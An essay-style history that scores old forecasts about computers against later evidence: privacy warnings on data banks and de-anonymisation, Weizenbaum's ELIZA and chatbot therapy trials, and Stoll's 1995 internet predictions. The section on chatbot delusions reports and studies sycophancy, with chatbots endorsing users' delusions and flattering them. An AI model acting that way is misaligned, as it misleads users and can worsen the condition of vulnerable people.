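Armer disagreed with people who argued that electronic payment would always cost too much for small purchases. He said that the cost of computing was falling tenfold every four years and that a transaction might one day cost a cent. He did not think that the right to pay cash would protect the privacy of anyone who rarely used it. For example, if a husband who always pays electronically withdraws cash to buy his wife's birthday present, she will see the large withdrawal on the monthly statement.

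Armer's best evidence came from a salary survey he had once run. To protect the people in it, he had companies punch the data onto cards without names and send them to an accounting firm, which shuffled the cards and passed them on. Each card carried little more than a salary, the date and subject of a degree, and one of three regions. Armer sorted the cards by salary, looked at the ten highest, and immediately recognized all ten people. He said anyone could find his own file as easily by searching for people aged 43 in southern California with a bachelor's degree from 1946.

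Armer reported that experts expected the cashless society to arrive between 1975 and 2000. He gave no date himself and doubted that the extreme case would come soon, if ever. He also noticed that no organised group defended privacy, and he thought market forces would do little to protect it. A credit bureau sells its reports to lenders, so the people in its files are not its customers.

### Wiesner's "information tyranny"

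The electrical engineer Jerome Wiesner, easily confused with Norbert Wiener, had been President Kennedy's science adviser and was about to become president of MIT. Writers disagree about when he coined his best-known phrase. Holt quotes it from Senate hearings in 1975, but it already appears in *The Information Revolution*, his statement to the Senate's subcommittee on constitutional rights on 11 March 1971. He used it again in a talk in May 1973, which Computers and Automation (1973) printed that December.

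The subcommittee was investigating the US Army, which had been keeping computerised files on civilians who opposed the Vietnam War. Wiesner told the senators that many students avoided political seminars and study groups because they feared that a record of attending might one day hurt their chances of a job. He was more afraid of gradual drift than of a malicious government. He thought the country could reach an "information tyranny" without anyone intending it, because every step "appeared to be constructive and useful".

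Wiesner thought that technical safeguards would help but that only law could protect people. Although he called himself "a communications specialist, not a legal expert", he proposed an independent watchdog, strict limits on surveillance, and a right for people to see most records about themselves. He was willing to accept a less efficient government in exchange for these protections. By 1973 the Watergate scandal had made him think he had been "clearly not worried enough" about deliberate abuse.

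At the same hearings the law professor Arthur Miller, a leading specialist, was as alarmed as the engineers. The newspaper report *Surveillance of civilians* (1971) quotes him telling senators that each American might be the subject of 10 to 20 dossiers and that the country stood "at 1984 minus 13 and counting".

### Westin and Baker look inside the computer rooms

Alan Westin, a professor of public law at Columbia University, was well placed to judge whether the alarm was justified. He had written *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), the standard book on the subject, which Armer called monumental. He and the sociologist Michael Baker ran a study for the National Academy of Sciences, published in 1972 as *Databanks in a Free Society*. According to Westin's summary in Computers and Automation, seven scholars visited 55 organisations with some of the most advanced computer systems in the country,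 including Bank of America, a credit bureau and the Social Security Administration. More than 1,500 organisations answered a postal survey.

Westin and Baker tested the common claim that computers lead organisations to collect more intimate information, merge separate files, and share them more widely. They found that computerisation was "not yet having such effects" in the overwhelming majority of the places they visited. Organisations had mostly carried over their old rules, good or bad, and still kept their most sensitive information on paper. Westin and Baker also said that many writers had described airline and charge-card systems wrongly because they had not looked at how the systems worked.

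Westin and Baker had much better evidence about 1972 than the engineers did. They visited the most computerised organisations, which are the best places to learn whether computers change an organisation. But they could see only what their hosts were willing to show, and a survey by post would not have uncovered secret surveillance. The 14 organisations they profiled included the FBI's crime records centre but no intelligence agency. In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been receiving copies of international telegrams since 1945. In the 1960s some companies had begun to supply them on magnetic tape, which the NSA's computers could search for names.

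Westin and Baker did not expect any technical development in the rest of the 1970s to change the basic problem. They thought the most important change would be that organisations could share data more easily and cheaply, which had also worried Baran. They asked for new laws by the middle of the decade, and warned that people who believed privacy was already lost might stop defending it.

They also wrote that privacy is a matter of social policy on which computer professionals are "fellow-citizens, not experts". That is fair for questions such as how much privacy to give up for cheaper welfare administration, where an engineer's vote should count for no more than a nurse's. But some questions about privacy policy are technical, such as whether a file without names is safe. Legislators who think it is will write different laws from those who have heard about Armer's ten cards.

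A federal advisory committee of engineers, lawyers, officials and others tried to combine these kinds of knowledge. Willis Ware, a RAND computer engineer, was its chairman when it reported in 1973. Its members included Miller and Joseph Weizenbaum, who would soon warn that speech recognition could make wiretapping easier. Most members began with no sense of urgency, but they changed their minds as they heard more than 100 witnesses. In HEW's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, which the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published, they proposed a law with five principles:

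- Nobody may keep a secret system of personal records.
- People must be able to find out what a record contains about them and how the organisation uses it.
- An organisation that collects information for one purpose may not use it for another without the person's consent.
- People must be able to correct their records.
- Organisations must make sure that their data are reliable and take precautions against misuse.

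The committee wanted these rules to cover every automated system of personal records, including those of private companies.

### Armer's four attributes today

Armer's scale can be checked against the share of transactions recorded. Federal Reserve surveys found that Americans made about 40 per cent of their payments in cash in 2012 and about 14 per cent in 2024. The experts Armer cited were too early, even those who said 2000, but they were right about the direction.

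The records have become more detailed than anybody predicted. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission reported on nine data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about people who are not their customers. One of them had 3,000 categories of data on nearly every American consumer. None of the three engineers foresaw that advertising would pay for so much of this collection. Westin and Baker came a little closer, since they objected to governments selling names and addresses to advertisers.

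Records also travel almost instantly, and they cover far more than payments. In the robbery case *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the FBI had obtained 12,898 location points for one man's phone over 127 days. The Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant for such records.

Centralisation happened mostly as Baran expected, through links between separate systems. Many companies each hold some of the data about a person and trade it with one another, so no single computer has to hold it all.

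### Files without names

Armer's ten cards were an informal demonstration, and the people on them were unusually easy to recognise because they had the highest salaries in a field he knew. Later researchers found that ordinary people are nearly as easy to identify. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, calculated in 2000 that 87 per cent of Americans probably had a unique combination of postal code, sex and date of birth. Philippe Golle repeated the calculation in 2006 with newer census data and got 63 per cent.

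The closest test of Armer's cashless society came in 2015, when Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied three months of credit card records for 1.1 million people, with the names removed. Knowing the shop and day of four purchases was enough to pick out a person's whole record 90 per cent of the time. An outsider would still need to learn about those purchases and know that the person was in the data. Critics also said that a person who is unique in a sample may not be unique in the population. Even so, Armer's advice to limit who can browse a file has held up better than the belief that removing names is enough to protect privacy.

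### What Snowden revealed

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the NSA, gave journalists documents about its surveillance. They showed that the agency was, among other things, collecting the numbers, times and durations of Americans' telephone calls in bulk, but not the conversations. Officials stressed that the records contained no names. Jonathan Mayer and Patrick Mutchler of Stanford University then picked 100 numbers at random from volunteers' call records and matched 91 of them to a name using web searches and a cheap commercial directory.

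Other documents described how the agency obtained emails and other material from companies including Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Users had given the companies this information to use their services, so the government did not need to build a data centre to collect it. Wiesner's warning about drift and Baran's about linked systems fit this better than Gallagher's about a single government file.

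The abuses that came to light were mostly small. The NSA's inspector general counted 12 cases since 2003 in which employees deliberately misused the agency's surveillance systems, often to look up partners or former partners. Armer had described the same weakness in 1968, when he told senators about an airline employee who, to be helpful, looked up a passenger's complete itinerary for a stranger.

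Some evidence also supports Wiesner's claim that surveillance frightens people away from lawful activity. Jonathon Penney (2016) found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism fell abruptly after Snowden's disclosures. Most of the people who stopped reading were presumably not terrorists. However, news events also affect traffic to such articles, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

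But Americans went on organising protests, suing their government and voting out presidents, so "tyranny" is too strong a word for what followed in the United States. It fits better in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, where Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that police were using a system that combined records of people's movements, phones and electricity use to choose whom to investigate. Wiesner had said that people who can't rely on the courts are at the mercy of administrators.

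### Federal files in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the federal government moved much closer to the plan that Gallagher feared. In March President Trump ordered federal agencies to share and consolidate their unclassified records to eliminate "information silos" and find waste and fraud. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team, sought access to tax, payroll and Social Security files. In June the Supreme Court let them see the Social Security records while a lawsuit continued.

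Other agencies used the linked files to act against individuals. Immigration officers submitted 1.28 million names to the tax agency, which in August supplied addresses for about 47,000 people. In November a federal judge blocked the sharing, holding that it was probably unlawful. The government also expanded a system that checks immigrants' eligibility for benefits so that state officials could use it to check the citizenship of tens of millions of registered voters. In January 2026 the Justice Department told a court that members of the cost-cutting team had shared Social Security data through an outside server the agency had not approved.

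Ruggles's plan was much less dangerous than the 2025 practice, because he wanted statistics and would have given researchers only totals, while officials in 2025 wanted to find particular people. But opponents said in 1966 that a government holding linked files would not stop at statistics, and the 2025 episode supports them. It also fits Wiesner's description of steps that seem useful, since the people who joined the files said they were doing it to catch fraud, which is a useful aim.

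### Did the laws leave companies free?

Holt quotes the historian Margaret O'Mara, who argues that the privacy campaigners of the 1960s made today's technology giants possible. They demanded to know what was in the files instead of limiting what went into them, and they wrote laws for government but not for business.

The history of the Privacy Act of 1974 supports her on the second point. Senator Sam Ervin's original bill would have covered private data banks too. *Senate Report No. 93-1183*, from the Senate Committee on Government Operations, records that the committee confined the rules to federal agencies and left private data banks to a study commission. In 1977 the commission recommended protections for several industries, but Congress enacted few of them. If lawmakers had adopted the 1973 committee's rule against using information for a new purpose without consent, data brokers' business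 would have been much harder to run.

But O'Mara's account is too hard on the people who gave the warnings. Ware's committee asked for rules on companies, Wiesner wanted a watchdog over private as well as public files, and Armer said the market would need prodding. In *The Coming Computer Utility*, Baran (1967) called for professional licensing standards to help protect privacy. The engineers saw the commercial danger, and Congress chose not to act on it, though it had regulated credit bureaus in 1970.

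Europe offers a rough test of whether a broader American law would have stopped Google and Facebook from collecting personal data so widely. Sweden passed a data law in 1973 that required a licence for computerised personal files, including private-sector ones, and other European countries followed with their own laws. Google and Facebook still collected data on most Europeans. That suggests passing a law was not enough, though a well-enforced American law might have worked because the companies developed their business in the United States.

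Holt adds that companies filled a vacuum left when the National Data Center failed, but this seems doubtful. The centre would have held tapes of census and economic data for researchers, not records of people's web searches or shopping. Credit bureaus were also building their files before Congress learned of the proposal.

### A self-defeating forecast?

Armer told senators in 1968 that the hearings had a very large effect on the centre's prospects, and Yorsz agrees that Congress and the press stopped it. So if the warning was that the government would build this particular data bank, the people who gave the warning prevented that.

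Baran had warned instead that connected computers would endanger privacy, and cancelling one building did not stop organisations from connecting them. As Dunn had already pointed out, compatible tapes did not need to be in the same place. In 1977 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which had published the five principles four years earlier, began comparing welfare rolls with federal payrolls by computer to look for fraud. The collection of personal data grew fastest in the private sector, where Congress did little. The warnings probably delayed the joining of federal files but did not prevent it.

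Denmark shows what might have happened if the centre had gone ahead. It gave every resident a personal number in 1968, and for decades its statistical office has linked tax, school and employment records for researchers, much as Ruggles wanted. Humlum and Vestergaard's study of chatbots and Danish pay relied on these linked records. Denmark has not become a police state. Gallagher and his witnesses were too pessimistic about what a well-run statistical centre would do, though Danes trust their officials more than Americans did during the Vietnam War.

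### The four counts

| Count | Baran, 1966–68 | Armer, 1968 | Wiesner, 1971 | Westin and Baker, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Right | Right | Right about surveillance and fear of it, not about tyranny in the US | Right for the organisations they visited |
| Size | Gave no measure, but the danger was real | Close to his extreme case for many purchases | Too large for the US so far | About right for 1972, but missed secret surveillance |
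| Timing | Gave no date; right that safeguards would lag behind | The experts he cited were too early | Gave no date | Right for most of the 1970s |
| Cause | Right about linking and falling costs | Right about cost and convenience, missed advertising | Right about useful steps, understated deliberate abuse | Right that policy matters more than the machine, but cheap sharing changed the policies |

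The engineers' predictions held up better than Wiener's about unemployment, partly because they were predicting less. They described what cheap, connected computers would make possible, which was within their own field, and they usually made their warnings conditional. Armer could demonstrate his main point with a pile of punched cards, while Wiener had to predict how a whole economy would respond.

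Westin and Baker's forecast went only to the end of the 1970s, so the later growth of data brokers and web tracking does not count against it. The engineers were right about what would become cheap enough to do. Westin and Baker had answered a different question, about what organisations were already doing, though a reader in 1975 would reasonably have thought that they had corrected the engineers.

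## The chatbot inventor who warned against computer therapists

Joseph Weizenbaum, a member of Ware's privacy committee, wrote ELIZA, an imitation psychotherapist, at MIT in the mid-1960s. People's reactions to it alarmed him so much that he spent the rest of his career criticising his own field. Most economists had doubted that Wiener's disaster over jobs would come, but the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby wanted what Weizenbaum warned against and was trying to build a computer therapist for hospital patients.

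### How ELIZA worked

Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) described the program in enough detail for readers to decide they could have written it themselves. The program searched each sentence for keywords, and if it found several, it worked on the one with the highest rank. Each keyword came with templates for cutting a sentence into pieces and rules for reassembling them into a reply.

If a user types "I am tired of my job," one template matches the words "I am" and keeps whatever follows. The template's rule puts "How long have you been" in front, and the computer changes "my" to "your" and prints HOW LONG HAVE YOU BEEN TIRED OF YOUR JOB. If the user answers "Since the spring," the computer finds no keyword and prints a stock phrase such as PLEASE GO ON. If the user then types "You bore me," another template picks out whatever is between "you" and "me," and the computer prints WHAT MAKES YOU THINK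 I BORE YOU.

This procedure does not depend on what the words mean. A user who typed "I am a prophet" would get the reply HOW LONG HAVE YOU BEEN A PROPHET.

Weizenbaum chose a psychiatrist's role because a psychiatrist can appear to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose and so supplies the understanding that the conversation needs.

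### Two factual claims and a moral one

Weizenbaum set out his objections in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He wrote that "extremely short exposures" to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", as quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*. His best-known example was his secretary's request that he leave the room so she could talk to ELIZA in private. He had reported in 1966 that some people were very hard to convince that the program was not human.

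This evidence is weak. Psychiatrists use "delusion" for a false belief that someone holds firmly against clear evidence, and wanting privacy is not a belief. People also want privacy when they write in a diary. In *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, the AI historian Pamela McCorduck (2020) describes the Soviet computer scientist Andrei Yershov typing intimate worries about his wife and children into Colby's version of the program while others watched, though he knew it was a machine. The people who mistook ELIZA for a human had not seen how it worked.

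The second factual claim concerned speech recognition, which the Defense Department was paying researchers to develop. Weizenbaum expected the machines to be so expensive that only governments and a few very large companies could afford them. He thought these buyers would use them to listen in on people, because they would make "monitoring of voice communication very much easier".

His moral claim was that there are "certain tasks which computers ought not be made to do", whether or not computers can do them. The computer scientist Bruce Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reduced the book's argument to three steps:

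1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because some human experience cannot be put into language.
3. Therefore it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

Buchanan objected that the first step is hard to apply, since people sometimes want to be anonymous, as when they vote. The argument also needs the further premise that help from something that doesn't fully understand you treats you as less than a whole person. But human therapists don't fully understand their patients either. Weizenbaum's answer was that a computer has not grown up as a person does. He set no limit on how intelligent a computer might become, but he thought this difference would always make its intelligence alien in some human matters.

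The conclusion is a value judgment and cannot be scored as right or wrong, but Weizenbaum attached a factual prediction to it. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), he wrote that his basic objection was that computer therapy would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects. A psychologist could test that by questioning patients before and after treatment.

### The psychiatrist, the astronomer and the hostile reviewer

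Colby, who worked at Stanford University, had collaborated with Weizenbaum before writing his own therapy program. He argued that patients in state psychiatric hospitals were lucky to see a therapist once a month, so a computer they could use at any time would be better than nothing. In a 1966 paper he and two colleagues suggested that one computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum found the idea repulsive. The two men also quarrelled over who deserved credit for the program, and McCorduck, who sided with Colby, suspected that Weizenbaum turned to moral arguments after losing that quarrel. Even if she was right, his motives would not determine whether his arguments were sound.

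The astronomer Carl Sagan, who had no more training in psychiatry than Weizenbaum, welcomed computer therapy. In 1975 he imagined rows of terminals like large telephone booths, where for a few dollars people could talk to an "attentive, tested and largely nondirective psychotherapist". ELIZA, however, had not been clinically tested.

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", reviewed Weizenbaum's book under the title "An Unreasonable Book". He called it "moralistic and incoherent" and accused Weizenbaum of a "more-human-than-thou" attitude. He thought a computer psychotherapist would be moral if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain, also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what the patient lost. McCarthy (1976) answered in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply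 and Challenge to a Debate* that an operation that destroys essential parts of a personality is not a cure.

This exchange narrowed the disagreement more than either man admitted. McCarthy accepted that a cure must leave the person intact. He thought work on a computer psychotherapist was premature, and assumed that anyone who built one would test its benefits and side effects as doctors test a treatment.

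### Computer therapy on trial

Colby and his son later sold a program called Overcoming Depression. When Wayne Bowers and colleagues tried it on depressed hospital patients in 1993, the patients did worse with it than with a human therapist. In 2017, the first randomised trial of a modern therapy chatbot tested Woebot, which delivered scripted exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. After two weeks, college students who used it had depression scores about 0.44 SD lower than students who only received information, but the groups did not differ in anxiety. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, similarly reports short-term falls in depression throughout and mixed results for anxiety.

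Woebot's makers wrote its replies in advance, whereas Therabot, developed by a team at Dartmouth College, generates its own, as ChatGPT does. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to four weeks with Therabot or to a waiting list. Among the depressed participants, scores on a 27-point symptom scale fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 points on the waiting list. Users rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist, a result that *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* also highlights.

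The waiting list is a weak comparison, because people who know they are getting no treatment may feel worse as a result. The trial cannot show whether Therabot is better than a human therapist or an ordinary chatbot. Staff read the messages and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct unsuitable replies. The researchers excluded people with active mania or psychosis, or a serious risk of suicide. Colby had wanted to help patients in state hospitals, many of whom had these problems, so the trial supports computer therapy for a healthier group than the one he had in mind.

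Allen Frances, who led the task force behind the 1994 edition of American psychiatry's diagnostic manual, agrees with Colby about milder cases and with Weizenbaum about severe ones. In *Warning*, Frances (2025) recalled finding ELIZA "dull and dim-witted" in the 1960s, but said that the chatbot therapy sessions he had reviewed recently were all good and some were brilliant. He thought the same chatbots were dangerous for people with psychosis, bipolar disorder or suicidal impulses, because their designers train them to validate whatever users say. He added that his opinions rested mostly on intuition and experience.

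### Five minutes a day with ChatGPT

One large experiment comes close to the conditions Weizenbaum had written about, short exposures and normal people. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a joint study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two styles of voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

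After a week, most participants showed little attachment to the chatbot. The average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. By the end, people with personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, by about 0.04 SD at most, and a little less dependent on the chatbot.

The result that drew most attention was that heavy users finished the study lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than light users, even after the researchers adjusted for initial loneliness. But participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month could have made someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to the chatbot. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot. We can learn little from it about the people who worry psychiatrists most, because even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day.

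### Do chatbots cause delusions?

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania (roughly 560,000 of about 800 million weekly users), and 0.15 per cent (1.2 million) had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

These numbers don't show whether the chatbot caused the problems. About one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so a product with 800 million users would have about 2.7 million with that illness alone if its users were typical of the world's population. OpenAI also had to infer the signs from text, and small errors in detecting rare events can greatly change the totals.

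For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients, or 0.013 per cent, whose psychosis seemed to have worsened with chatbot use. For 17 of the 28 it was a first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients who had used chatbots harmlessly. Yet 25 had taken psychiatric drugs before, and the researchers judged that a chatbot had set off new symptoms in only three previously healthy people.

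Vanderbilt's figure is probably too low, because it includes only cases in which a clinician thought to ask about chatbots and wrote down the answer. It also measures something different from OpenAI's estimate, although Bergson and colleagues thought the two converged. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of psychosis, whatever the cause, while the hospital team counted patients whom a chatbot seemed to have made worse.

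The hospital team found another 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. People with psychosis have worked the technology of their day into their delusions for more than a century, according to the review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*. A delusion about a chatbot therefore doesn't show that the chatbot caused it.

Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, studied 185 reports that a support group had collected from people who believed a chatbot had caused harm. About half came from users themselves and the rest from relatives, partners and others. Clinicians judged that 102 reports described delusions, most often of grandeur, and that in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the user's beliefs. Four reports described a suicide. The median user had been talking to chatbots for a year,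 far longer than the "extremely short exposures" Weizenbaum described. Morrin and colleagues said their data could not show how common such harm is or whether chatbots cause it, since everyone in the sample had come forward to report harm.

Case reports contain more medical detail but have the same problem. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a Danish psychiatrist's strongest example, a student in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. Over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use, he became convinced that he had found a way to predict the stock market and protect Europe from American tariffs, and the chatbot kept confirming his beliefs. Seven months after leaving hospital, he was well and working full time. Østergaard concluded that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. But mania often first appears in people's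 twenties, and nobody can know whether this student would have become ill without ChatGPT.

Other cases have more obvious alternative explanations. The patient in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) had taken drugs. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers, but who arrived at hospital with a fever after a week without sleep.

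Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist in training at the University of California, San Francisco, describes in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* a patient who takes a lot of showers at the start of a manic episode. The showers are a sign of the mania, not its cause, and heavy chatbot use could likewise be a sign of illness. Sarma also thinks a chatbot might make an episode worse or bring it on sooner, but is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no vulnerability to it.

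### Agreement as a mechanism

The best reason to suspect chatbots contribute is that researchers can explain how they would. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people like agreement. Researchers call the resulting tendency to flatter and agree *sycophancy*. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too sycophantic.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that constant agreement can mislead even a perfectly logical person. In a made-up example, a man thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that his boss is reading his email, or odds of 1 to 9. Some facts are twice as likely if he is right, and others are twice as likely if he is wrong. An honest adviser would report both kinds, and they would tend to cancel out. A sycophantic chatbot reports only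 the first kind. Each such fact doubles the odds, so after five the odds are 32 to 9, or 78 per cent. Making chatbots more accurate would not remove the danger, because every fact they report may already be true.

An experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) supports this. More than 500 people tried to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers with help from a chatbot. If the real rule is "any rising numbers", someone who suspects "even numbers going up in twos" will learn nothing from more examples that fit this guess. Participants who received unbiased examples found the rule about five times as often as those who used an ordinary chatbot, and ordinary chatbots also made people more confident in wrong answers. Because the researchers chose which chatbot each person used, this is evidence that the chatbots caused the differences. But a mistake about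 a number puzzle is very different from believing that one is a prophet.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore and colleagues, 2026) examined about 391,000 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who said that chatbots had harmed them. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) then classified the messages and found that 28.6 per cent of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion, compared with 15.3 per cent of the users'. It compared a statistical model in which each side's delusional messages could make the other's more likely with one in which chatbots had no influence on users. The first fit the data better by far more than chance would produce (log-likelihoods of about −128,699 and −130,193), so the chatbots' messages helped to predict what users wrote next. A third influence, such as a worsening illness, could still have driven both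 sides' messages, and the sample included only users who reported harm.

No study yet shows that a chatbot caused a clinical delusion in somebody who would otherwise have stayed well. The evidence shows that chatbot use and delusions occur together, and that chatbots often reinforce false beliefs people already hold. Researchers cannot ethically try to make people psychotic, so better evidence will probably have to come from a natural experiment, for example if first episodes of psychosis rose wherever a company released a more sycophantic model and fell after it withdrew the model.

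Lawsuits have not answered the question either. By early 2026 families had filed at least five wrongful-death suits against AI companies. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help. In January 2026 Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, and Google agreed to settle several families' claims, so no court ruled on whether the chatbots had caused the alleged harm in those cases.

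### What became of the listening machines

Weizenbaum was wrong about who could afford speech recognition. Ordinary phones now come with it, deaf people use it to follow conversations, and doctors use it to write notes. He did not foresee that it would also bring people closer to computer therapy. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* recounts how OpenAI's head of safety talked to ChatGPT's voice mode about stress in 2024, felt "heard & warm", and wondered whether therapy was like this.

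Weizenbaum was right that spies would want speech recognition. McCarthy had called the idea that the Pentagon funded such research in order to eavesdrop "baseless". Weizenbaum replied that he had actually said large organisations would use the machines for snooping once they existed. The NSA was already searching cables by computer in 1975, and he inferred that only technical limits kept it from doing the same with telephone calls. In 2015 the Intercept reported, citing Snowden's documents, that the agency had been turning recorded calls into rough, searchable text for about a decade.

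### How the forecasts scored

| Count | Weizenbaum on delusions | Weizenbaum on speech recognition | Colby and Sagan on computer therapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Partly right: chatbots reinforce some users' delusions | Right about eavesdropping, but missed the benefits | Right for milder depression |
| Size | Far too large: such cases seem rare among "quite normal people" | Too large: most uses are ordinary | Moderate benefits over weeks, unproven for the severely ill |
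| Timing | Wrong about ELIZA; cases appeared some 50 years later | Gave no date; the NSA was using it within about 30 years | Gave no date; good trials took about 50 years |
| Cause | Right that users credit programs with understanding, but missed sycophancy | Right that machines would save listeners' labour, wrong about cost | Right that patients would use a therapist who was always available |

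Specialist training does not explain who was right about therapy, since Sagan had none and made much the same forecast as Colby. Training mattered more for the warnings about delusions. In 2023, before most of the known cases, Østergaard asked in a psychiatric journal whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. Weizenbaum had thought everyone was at risk after a few minutes at a keyboard. Østergaard's narrower warning fits the Vanderbilt records much better, although his own later patient had no known vulnerability.

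## An astronomer against the internet: Clifford Stoll in 1995

Weizenbaum worried about people confiding in a computer. By 1995 millions of people were using computers to communicate with each other, and the astronomer Clifford Stoll thought this would be bad for them too. People still share his warning as a joke.

Stoll knew networks well. In the 1980s he helped run the computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California. Boing Boing's *A profile of Cliff "Cuckoo's Egg" Stoll, a pioneering "hacker hunter"* (2019) recounts that he noticed a 75-cent discrepancy in the accounts there. He traced it to German hackers who were using the lab's machines to get into American military networks for the Soviet Union, a story he told in his popular book *The Cuckoo's Egg* (1989). When he turned against the internet he was 44 and had been online for two decades, according to Poynter (2015). But he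 had no special training in shopping habits, loneliness or schooling.

Stoll's essay "The Internet? Bah!" appeared in *Newsweek* on 27 February 1995, just before his book *Silicon Snake Oil*. Many people now remember it as predicting that the internet would fail. The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995* even prints, in quotation marks, a sentence about hardware and software reaching their limit in the mid-1990s that is not in the essay, which the same page reproduces in full. Stoll told a newspaper that year, in a remark archived by Elon University, that he had nothing against the internet but thought people accepted it too blindly. He did claim, though, both that people would not use networks for many of the things enthusiasts promised and that networks would do harm.

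### What people would not do online

Most of the famous mistakes are of the first kind. The claims below come from the essay, the book and the quotations in Elon University's *More from Clifford Stoll*.

| Stoll in 1995 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Scoffed at buying books online | Amazon opened the same year |
| Scoffed at ordering airline tickets online | Alaska Airlines was selling them by the end of 1995 |
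| No online database would replace the daily newspaper | US weekday circulation fell from about 58 million in 1995 to about 21 million in 2022 |
| Video on demand would remain a dream | Netflix began streaming in 2007, and the rental chain Blockbuster filed for bankruptcy in 2010 |
| The telephone would not merge with the computer | Apple released the iPhone in 2007 |
| Ethernet, the usual way of wiring computers together, would be obsolete within ten years | It has about 7 billion ports worldwide |
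| People working from home would not replace offices | About 23 per cent of American workers did some work from home in early 2024, but most did none |

Stoll deserves some credit on the last row and on shopping. He mocked the forecast that stores would become obsolete, and in 2024 Americans still spent about 84 per cent of their retail money offline. He also wrote that no CD-ROM could replace a competent teacher. Dan Goldhaber and colleagues (2022) found that American pupils whose schools taught remotely for most of 2020–21 lost more ground in mathematics than pupils whose schools reopened, even though the remote pupils had a teacher on the screen.

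The reasons he gave were mostly accurate for 1995. He spent 15 minutes online looking for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar and didn't find it. He saw no trustworthy way to send money, and he said his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month. But engineers were already working on several of these problems. The 1995 Blog's *22 years after, 'Newsweek' takes red pen to flawed Internet column* (2017) points out that the search engine AltaVista arrived before the end of the year. Stoll and Wiener were both wrong about the subject they knew best. Wiener had expected engineers to solve hard problems too soon, whereas Stoll expected them to leave fairly easy ones unsolved.

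Stoll's worst mistake may have been his reassurance in *Silicon Snake Oil* that Big Brother would have trouble tracing people because "simple obscurity and the high cost of uncovering information" would protect them. Paul Armer had told senators in 1968 how fast that cost was falling. Stoll had followed a spy through a chain of military computers, so he was better placed than most people to see the problem.

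In 2010 Stoll commented on an online discussion of the essay. "Of my many mistakes, flubs, and howlers, few have been as public," he wrote. He explained that he had been trying to counter a tide of commentary claiming that the internet would solve everyone's problems. He said he now reminds himself that he might be wrong whenever he thinks he knows what is happening. He did not say which claims he was taking back.

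### What networks would do to people

Stoll's warnings of harm have received less attention. He described the internet as a "wasteland of unfiltered data", without editors or reviewers, where people shouted, harassed one another and sent anonymous threats. He expected schools to sacrifice music and art for computers. He also wrote that "computers and networks isolate us from one another."

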